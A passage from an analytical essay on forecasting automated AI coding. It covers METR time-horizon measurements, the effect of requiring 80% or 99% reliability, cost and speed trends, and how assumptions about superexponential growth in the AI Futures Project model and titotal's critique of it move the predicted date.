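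Nine months later, Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found a falling rate for every model. If Hamilton's curve is right, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, so their horizons at high success rates are even shorter. The table applies all three curves to a system with a 50% horizon of one work month, using the shape Hamilton found for a typical model.

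| Success rate | Logistic curve, with a fivefold drop to 80% | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (Weibull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 167 hours | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| 80% | 33 hours | 54 hours | 25 hours |
| 90% | 13 hours | 25 hours | 7 hours |
| 99% | 48 minutes | 2.4 hours | 9 minutes |

The curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and about 17 at 99%. When Hamilton fitted the logistic and Weibull curves to METR's data, those two alone differed by a factor of 20 at 99%. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve. He thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability, but concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

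Requiring a higher success rate can lengthen the required horizon by almost as much as the gap between Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 work months at 80%. On the logistic curve, a system that completed projects of that length 99% of the time would have an 80% horizon of just over five years, about half of Lifland's original ten. Someone could therefore agree with Jurkovic about how long a laboratory's projects are and still end up close to Lifland by tolerating fewer failures. Requiring 90% would raise the 80% horizon only to about four months.

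### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks in total, including 31 that take eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of those 31.

With 31 tasks, even a perfect score would be weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all 31 in one attempt each, but a system that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 20% chance, although it fails five times as often. With 300 tasks, the first system would fail about three and the second about 15, a difference large enough to notice. The tasks also have to be varied, or they may not include the kind that the system would fail in real use.

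Faulty tasks are another obstacle. If 2% of the tasks had errors that made them impossible to pass, even a flawless system would score 98%, and METR would have to put its 99% horizon at zero. The error rate therefore has to be well below 1%, which is hard to achieve in a suite of complicated software tasks.

Even the fivefold drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is uncertain. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour, about a tenth as long. The gap was this large partly because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the whole fitted curve. When METR changed all the failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. With a tenfold drop, the 99% horizon in the table's logistic column would be about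 five minutes instead of 48.

Errors in the human times also exaggerate the drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. METR found that 20% of its staff's estimates were off by more than a factor of four. Some tasks estimated to be short are really long, and an agent's failures on them lower its 80% horizon. METR's rough guess is that correcting for this would raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%. A fivefold drop would then become threefold, as in Ord's original model, but METR regards the size of the correction as very uncertain.

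It is also unclear whether the 80% should refer to tasks of average difficulty for their length or to tasks picked at random. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. A system might therefore succeed 80% of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, but much less often on one-hour tasks picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes on average tasks and less than one minute on random ones. METR's published figure was 15 minutes.

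Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's method comes closer to measuring success on random tasks. Barry's model, which also used random tasks, gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Random tasks are the right standard for an automated coder, because a company without engineers has no one else to do the unusually hard jobs.

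### When four successes in five are enough

An 80% success rate is more than enough when failures are easy to spot and cheap to fix. Suppose a job takes an engineer 40 hours, an AI attempt costs as much as one hour of the engineer's time, and checking the result takes the engineer two hours. If the engineer redoes the one job in five that fails, the average job costs as much as 3 + 0.2 × 40 = 11 hours of the engineer's time, which saves the company almost three-quarters of the original cost. Even at a 50% success rate, it would save more than 40%.

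The result is very different if nobody notices the failure. A hidden bug in a training run might waste computing power worth 1,000 hours of an engineer's time. At 80% success, the expected loss is 200 hours per job, five times as long as the job would take by hand. The AI would be worth using only if it succeeded at least about 96% of the time, or somewhat less often if engineers also introduced such bugs. METR thinks that some tasks where mistakes matter and are hard to detect are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

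In the first example, the engineer fixes the AI's failures, but a company with an automated coder has no engineers to do this, so its AI has to fix them itself. If failures are random and the company can recognise them, a second attempt raises an 80% success rate to 96% and a third raises it to 99.2%. Further attempts don't help if the AI fails the same 20% of jobs every time.

METR's data suggest that most failures are repeatable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted a task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría on the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. This length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the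 ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and attempts were independent, it would be about seven times shorter on the logistic curve used above.

Redwood Research likewise attributes a 50% success rate mostly to differences between tasks, and calls "reliability" a slightly unnatural word for it. Running an 80% system three times therefore probably won't raise its success rate to 99%. A different model might do better, as might an agent that can see why its first attempt failed. Agents already correct themselves in this way for days on software that is easy to test. Automated coders are most likely to fail at jobs where they can't detect their own failures.

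Repeated attempts at the same task also help test whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, as Ord came to believe. If they do, a system that gets through the first month of a project without failing has a better chance of getting through the second. But the failure rate can also appear to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour ones. A constant failure rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten hours. The agent therefore seems to improve as it works, even though its failure rate never changes within any task.

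Zhao proves that we can't use METR's curves to tell this illusion from a real fall in the failure rate, and uses repeated attempts to look for a real fall. No model's results clearly showed one. The results for the five leading models in METR's older data suggested that the failure rate rises during at least part of a task, as it would if mistakes compounded. This finding depends on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify, and it disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks on which METR timed people. For now, the success of agents on short tasks gives little reason to expect them to become steadier on long ones.

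### What interventions cost

Agents at AI labs often succeed after a person steps in, a result between success and failure. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes, leaving out those it was unsure about.

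Success rates from real use can therefore overstate what the agents can do unaided. The 35% success rate of OpenAI's agents implies a 50% horizon of just under three hours and an 80% horizon of about half an hour. If every task in which a researcher intervened would otherwise have failed, the agents' unaided success rate would be less than 18%, which implies a 50% horizon of less than an hour and an 80% horizon of about ten minutes. The true figures are probably somewhere in between, since researchers also intervene to save time or because they have changed their minds about what they want.

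Even if a researcher has to spend five minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task, the company saves nearly 99% of the labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, so its researchers evidently found the agents worth supervising.

If superhuman coders needed help on the same share of tasks, they would overwhelm the people supervising them. An agent 30 times as fast as the best engineer would finish that engineer's six-hour task in 12 minutes, or five such tasks an hour. Thirty agents for each current engineer would finish 150 tasks an hour. If half of those tasks needed help, each engineer would have to intervene 75 times an hour. To reduce this to once an hour, the agents would have to complete more than 99% of six-hour tasks unaided. A faster system can make more attempts and redo bad work sooner, but it also needs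 to be far more reliable for people to keep up.

### Thirty times faster and cheaper

The last named gap on Lifland and Jurkovic's list was the time it would take to get from a system that can do all the coding at human speed and cost to one that is 30 times faster and cheaper. Lifland's median estimate was 6.9 months, Jurkovic's was 6 and FutureSearch's was 13.5, all assuming the 2024 rate of progress.

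These estimates are based mostly on how quickly AI prices had been falling. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of r each year, a thirtyfold fall takes 12 × ln(30) / ln(r) months.

| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Months for a thirtyfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Jurkovic's comparisons of similar models | 18 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's median across several benchmarks | 10 |
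| 200-fold | Epoch AI's median for trends from January 2024 | 8 |
| 1,000-fold | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench | 6 |

Lifland's median requires prices to fall about 370-fold a year, faster than either of Epoch AI's medians. He chose a faster rate for two reasons. Epoch AI tracked the price per token, but newer models may also use fewer tokens for the same task. Its trends also began at prices below the cost of human work, whereas he expected prices to fall fastest when a level of performance was newly possible and still very expensive. He acknowledged, however, that the improvement between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually large.

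Jurkovic's median is harder to reconcile with his evidence. GPT-4o mini roughly matched GPT-4 about a year and a half later at a small fraction of the price, and DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet half a year later at about a third of the price. He concluded from each comparison that prices were falling about tenfold a year. At that rate a thirtyfold fall takes 18 months, three times his median. He also cited one much faster fall, on a set of visual puzzles, and noted that the first capable system might already be cheap. If it is not, his evidence supports a longer delay than FutureSearch's.

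FutureSearch started from Epoch AI's rate of 50-fold a year, which gives about ten months, and allowed for the chance that lower prices would not bring enough speed. If the price and the time per task each had to improve 30-fold separately, the total improvement would be 900-fold. At ten-fold a year that would take about three years, which FutureSearch considered too conservative.

Whether a cheaper system is also faster depends on how it becomes cheaper. If it needs a thirtieth of the tokens, at the same price and speed per token, it also finishes in a thirtieth of the time. This is roughly what happened between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost the same per token and ran at similar speeds. If the price per token falls instead, the gain in speed is much smaller. In Epoch AI's data, models that were 300 times cheaper were only about 3.5 times faster, so a thirtyfold fall in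 price would roughly double the speed. The company would then have to use the savings to run more agents in parallel, which helps only with work that can be split up. Lifland expected systems to become cheaper by using fewer tokens, an important assumption behind his short delay.

When Lifland extrapolated task horizons directly, he used a shorter delay of four months, because METR's agents were already well below human cost. He estimated that they were about five times faster than people on average. They were about 30 times cheaper on the median task, but only five to ten times cheaper on average. This gap suggests that a minority of tasks, which a laboratory also has to pay for, were much more expensive relative to human work.

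### Whether the first capable system would already be cheap

The price data behind these estimates end in early 2025. Checking the estimates against 2026 would require the price of completing the same coding jobs, to the same standard, at two different dates. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures can't be used for the check because $7,000 could cover one very hard job or a hundred easy ones. Total spending can also rise while the price of each job falls, because people hand over more work.

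Individual projects from 2026 give some idea of prices, though not of their trend. Claude Opus 4.7 reconstructed the gotree toolkit for $251, or between about 40 cents and $3 for each hour of human work replaced, at six to 49 times human speed. The superhuman coder budget calculated earlier, $11,000 for a year of a top engineer's work, comes to about $5.50 an hour. AI therefore already met the price requirement on this job, and perhaps the speed requirement. But the task came with excellent feedback, and the $251 excludes failed attempts at other programs.

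This evidence favours a possibility that Jurkovic raised only in passing, that developers will keep running costs low and the first system able to do all the coding will be "cheap out-of-the-box". His main guess was that the first such systems would be prohibitively expensive, and that their price would have to fall 10- to 100-fold before they cost less per hour than an engineer.

Whether the first system to fully automate a company's coding is expensive or cheap depends on whether the company can buy ability by spending more on each task. If it can, it will probably first automate its coding with huge numbers of attempts and long runs, then wait for prices to fall. Redwood Research's long horizons on easily checked software support this possibility, since they assume a budget similar to what a human would cost. If extra spending achieves little, the company has to wait for a better model,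 which will do the work at its ordinary price. Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, and Lifland and Jurkovic thought that giving them ten times as long would raise a 40% success rate by at most ten percentage points. The last tasks to be automated are likely to be hard to check, so extra spending should help least with them. That makes a cheap first system more likely than Jurkovic's main guess suggests, and the wait for prices to fall could be close to zero.

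Speed is less certain, because a faster model doesn't shorten the wait for code to compile or experiments to run. A superhuman coder could therefore arrive noticeably later than a system that can merely do the job.

Speed and cost are unlikely to delay an automated coder much. The definition sets no minimum speed per agent, and 5% of a $100 billion compute budget would allow $10 million a year for each of 500 engineers replaced. The definition uses the budget of December 2025, which was smaller, but even a $10 billion budget would allow $1 million per engineer, so a system could cost several times as much as most of the engineers it replaced and still qualify.

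## Whether any finite horizon marks the point, and how much it moves the date

Jurkovic's required horizon was 1.5 work months and Lifland's is about 125 work years, both finite. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect AI systems to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the systems' horizons would have no limit. If they are right, the trend will pass any finite horizon on its way to infinity, and changing the required horizon may hardly change the date.

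### The argument for an unbounded horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes the people who finish it, so a task has a place on the scale only if some skilled person can do it. Kwa and colleagues therefore reason that an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 80%, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. Such an AI could still fail at tasks that no human could ever finish, since those don't count. (The AI Futures Project reproduces the passage in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. titotal is the pen name of a physicist who criticized the April 2025 forecast.)

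If anyone ever builds a system with an infinite horizon, horizons must at some point grow superexponentially, because an exponential trend gives a finite horizon at every date. The change could come as a sudden jump after years of steady growth, though Lifland thinks a gradual acceleration is more likely. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo says that even someone who expects a jump should be unsure when it will come, and so should spread its probability over many years.

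Kokotajlo has a toy model of why horizons might accelerate, which he discussed with a reader in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. An AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person makes faster progress and eventually overtakes it. The horizon is the time at which that happens:

horizon = AI's head start / (person's rate of progress − AI's rate of progress)

Suppose an AI starts 10 points ahead of a person who gains 5 points an hour. If the AI gains 4 points an hour, the person overtakes it after 10 hours, so its horizon is 10 hours. If it gains 4.5 points an hour, its horizon is 20 hours. If it gains 5, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

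The reader objected that progress doesn't follow straight lines, because people and AI systems both slow down and reach a ceiling beyond which more time doesn't help. Kokotajlo agreed but said that curved versions of the model lead to the same qualitative conclusion. That seems right for a contest between the two, since a person whose ceiling is lower than the AI's may never overtake it. The harder problem is that METR doesn't measure how people and AI systems perform against each other.

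### Why METR's measure might stay finite

METR records the share of tasks that an AI completes, not how often it beats a person. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in their original forecast that horizons measured this way might stay finite forever. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, even for skilled people, and METR's human baseliners had a 50% horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI that matched those baseliners at every task length would also have a horizon of about 90 minutes, even though hiring the baseliners instead would not get a company better results at any length.

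Daniel Filan gave a more extreme case when he interviewed Lifland on AXRP. He described tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that this person finishes in an hour. METR would count them as one-hour tasks. An AI that completed 30% of them would be far better at them than people are, but its 50% horizon would be less than an hour. Lifland accepted the point. He prefers a definition in which a suitable person keeps trying for as long as it takes, so that a hard task counts as a long one.

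The AI Futures Project also changes what counts as success. In its reply to titotal, an AI must finish as quickly as the median person who does similar work at the company, and it may use only a proportionate share of the computing power set aside for automation. A task that takes people a year therefore gives the AI a year and a lot of computing power, while a one-minute task gives it a minute. With this allowance, the reply considers three possible success curves for an AI that is better than people at planning and correcting its mistakes:

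- Success rises with task length, because the AI makes better use of the extra time than people do.
- Success falls with length but levels off above 80%.
- Success eventually falls below 80%, but only on extremely long tasks.

The 80% horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the last. Lifland considers the first two substantially more likely but doesn't rule out the last.

He tests this by imagining a company's own coders sped up a hundredfold. In the time an ordinary coder gets for a task, a sped-up coder can make 100 attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A chance above 1.6% per attempt is enough for an overall success rate of 80%.

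This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the coder can tell when one has worked. Neither assumption is safe for AI, because current agents tend to either pass a given task every time or fail it every time, and they do worst where they can't check their own work. If an AI had a blind spot that ruined a quarter of year-long projects, even a million attempts per project would not raise its success rate to 80%. The argument for an infinite horizon is therefore good for a system without such blind spots, but much weaker for one that is merely very fast.

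METR's method would also have trouble recording an infinite horizon. If success declines with task length, its logistic curve falls towards zero on long enough tasks, so it can't represent a success rate that levels off at 85%. The method would instead give an enormous horizon that shifts greatly with small changes in the success rates. Suppose an AI completes 95% of one-hour tasks and 90% of 1,000-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points puts its 80% horizon at about 900 work years. If the AI completes 91% of the 1,000-hour tasks instead, the horizon becomes nearly 13,000 work years, about 14 times as long.

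### Whether an automated coder needs an unbounded horizon

The reader who questioned Kokotajlo's straight lines argued that a finite horizon would mark superhuman coding, because an automated coder only has to replace the people a company has, and none of them works on a project forever. An engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time engineering software, so the longest task one person could complete would take ten years. On this view, an AI with an 80% horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, and the reader suspected that a month might be enough.

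The argument works if a horizon literally refers to useful work, and it happens to give the same figure as Lifland's original median. But a team can complete a program too long for any single career. Lifland's 125 years is also a position on METR's scale, not the length of an actual project, so it isn't refuted by the fact that nobody has a 125-year career.

The same reader compared AI to chess programs. We could measure the difficulty of a chess puzzle by how long a grandmaster takes to solve it, and programs far stronger than any grandmaster still don't solve infinitely long puzzles. The AI Futures Project's reply to titotal distinguishes two meanings of length. If length means the number of steps a problem requires, every finite system has a limit. If it means human time, a chess program only has to solve the puzzles that grandmasters can solve, and it may solve all of them without reaching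 a limit. The AI Futures Project uses human time, as METR does, so the chess comparison is a weaker objection than it seems.

Kokotajlo nevertheless said it was reasonable to combine an exponential trend with a lower required horizon, and that the model allows this. In the December post, he had admitted that when he switched the model to exponential growth, he wasn't sure he should keep his required horizon the same, because the switch changed how he interpreted horizons in general. Someone who thinks a system can replace all coders while its measured horizon is still a few months doesn't need the trend to reach infinity first, while someone who thinks AI will be far past human level on METR's tasks before it can replace the last coder will tend to want a very high threshold and a trend that reaches it quickly. Combining one person's threshold with the other's growth curve can produce a date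 that neither would defend.

### From a required horizon to an amount of compute

To convert a required horizon into effective compute, the December 2025 model uses a "doubling difficulty growth factor", written d, which determines how much additional compute each doubling of the horizon needs. If the next doubling requires effective compute to grow by τ factors of ten, the one after it requires dτ, then d²τ, and so on. The total for n doublings is

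τ × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

factors of ten, or simply τ × n when d is 1. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, a lower value gives superexponential growth, and a higher one makes each doubling harder than the last. When d is less than 1, the total approaches τ / (1 − d) however large n becomes, so a finite amount of compute produces an infinite horizon.

Small differences in d greatly change the compute required. Kwa estimates that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so four months of growth multiplies it by about 2.35. If the next doubling of the horizon takes that much growth and d is 1, going from a three-hour horizon to one of 125 work years requires about 1.1 million times as much effective compute. If d is 0.9, it requires about 1,100 times as much.

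The model tracks compute instead of calendar time because the link between the two may change. Lifland explained on AXRP that the horizon trend would slow because investment, chip production and the hiring of researchers can't keep growing at their present rates, and that AI that speeds up research would make it faster. The growth factor describes only whether the horizon gets easier to extend as it gets longer. The model calculates the effects of compute, researchers and automation separately.

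### How far the threshold moves the date

A simpler calculation in calendar time converts a required horizon into a date. Suppose the best 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, which is within the margin of error of Naam's four-hour reading for Claude Mythos Preview, and that horizons double every four months. Reaching a work month of 167 hours, which is 54 times as long, would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 months. In the last column of the table, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

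| Required horizon at 80% success | Doublings | Steady four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 18 months (November 2027) |
| One work year | 9.3 | 37 months (June 2029) | 25 months (June 2028) |
| Ten work years | 12.7 | 51 months (August 2030) | 29 months (October 2028) |
| 125 work years | 16.3 | 65 months (October 2031) | 33 months (February 2029) |
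| 1,200 work years | 19.6 | 78 months (November 2032) | 35 months (April 2029) |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 40 months (September 2029) |

The longest finite horizon in the table is 14,400 times the shortest. If every doubling takes the same time, that difference moves the date by about four and a half years. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it moves the date by less than a year and a half, and going from a 125-year horizon to an infinite one adds only seven months.

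The shape of the growth matters little to a forecaster who thinks a one-month horizon is enough, because the two columns then differ by only five months. For one who requires 125 years, they differ by 32 months, which is more than the whole effect of the threshold in the last column. Two forecasters can disagree about both the threshold and the shape of the growth and still expect similar dates. One who requires a month and assumes steady growth would get April 2028, while one who requires 125 years and assumes shrinking doublings would get February 2029, ten months later.

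Believing that growth is superexponential does little by itself to determine the date. Lifland pointed out that a factor of 0.99 is technically superexponential but has little time to build up. In the 125-year row, it would bring the date forward by only about five months compared with steady growth. The horizon would become infinite after 400 months, compared with 80 months at 0.95 and 40 at 0.9. The date also depends on the length of the next doubling. If that took seven months, METR's long-run figure, every date in the table would be 1.75 times as far from May 2026.

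Kwa points out in a January note for METR that the growth factor alone can move the full model's date anywhere from 2028 to 2050. That range is probably wider than the table's because compute and staff grow more slowly in the model's later years. If d is high and the required horizon is long, much of the necessary compute has to come from those slower years.

In Kokotajlo's forecast, which uses a lower threshold, the assumed trend could also matter as much as any plausible change in the required horizon. With his original requirement of three years, replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth at the faster recent rate, with the horizon doubling about every four months, brought the date forward to 2030.

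### titotal's critique and the revision

titotal published the most thorough criticism of the April 2025 forecast in June of that year. One of the main complaints, as the AI Futures Project recounts it, was that the forecast gave too much weight to superexponential growth. Lifland had put 45% on that possibility, 45% on exponential growth and 10% on something slower. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and the first took 4.5 months at the median. The doublings therefore added up to infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever horizon a superhuman coder required.

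The assumption made the disagreement between the two forecasters matter much less. Starting from the 15-minute horizon used in the forecast, this curve reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months after about 29 months and Lifland's ten years after about 37. An 80-fold difference in the required horizon therefore moves the date by less than eight months, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research.

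titotal also noticed that the date of infinity didn't depend on the starting horizon. If AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work today, the curve would still reach infinity in 45 months. It would spend 44 of them getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, and then cover everything from 15 minutes to infinity in one.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on what AI can already do. If the doubling at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one at 15 nanoseconds should take about 16 years, and the horizon would then take more than 160 years to reach infinity. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. It also makes the forecast depend heavily on measuring the current doubling time well, since an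 error of one month in the first doubling moves the date when the horizon reaches infinity by ten months.

The critique was largely right about the evidence for the choice of curve. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched the past closely. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its original reasoning was underdeveloped. It defended superexponential growth mainly with the conceptual arguments about infinite horizons and planning skills, and now thought such growth deserved a probability above 45%. By August 2026 Lifland had raised his probability to about 90%, though with a wide range for how strong the effect would be.

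The forecast changed for other reasons. titotal had run the model backwards and found that it did not match past horizons or plausible past speed-ups from AI. The group traced this largely to a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the pace of research, and fixing the bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. This fix, corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own corrections moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

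Fixing the bug that titotal found made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential one fit them worse. The group admits this was luck, since it hadn't checked the fit before publishing. The fix also moved the date slightly further than replacing Jurkovic's required horizon with Lifland's would have on the original curve. The disputed assumption had more weight after the exchange than before.

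### What could reveal the shape of growth

Lifland set the growth factor partly by intuition. He compared how hard it would be for AI to go from one to four hours, from one to four weeks and from one to four years, without looking at what his answers would imply. Comparing hours with weeks implied a factor of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied about 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92 because 0.7 fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. His intuitions suggest that the factor isn't constant, and that horizons accelerate only mildly at first and then sharply once they reach weeks or months. METR's older data cover seconds to hours, so they could hardly show this.

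For the same reason, the faster growth since 2024 is weak evidence. Kokotajlo also noted that progress on other benchmarks had sped up, although the theory doesn't predict superexponential growth for them. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had begun to train models much more by trial and error, which they can't keep scaling up at the same rate. Clearer evidence would be horizons accelerating relative to general measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the group expects to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor.

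Another sign would be a success rate that falls less steeply as tasks get longer, which should happen if AI is getting better at long tasks in particular. Lifland expects this eventually but told Filan that it didn't seem to be happening yet. METR's success curve for Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually flat, but partly because the model failed some very easy tasks, which the theory doesn't predict.

It will take more than a year to tell whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Starting from 3.1 hours, a horizon that doubles every four months reaches 25 hours after one year. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches 32 hours. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models, which is too wide to distinguish these results. After two years the horizons would be about 200 and 1,300 hours. A suite with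 enough long tasks could detect that difference, but by then both horizons would already be longer than a work month.
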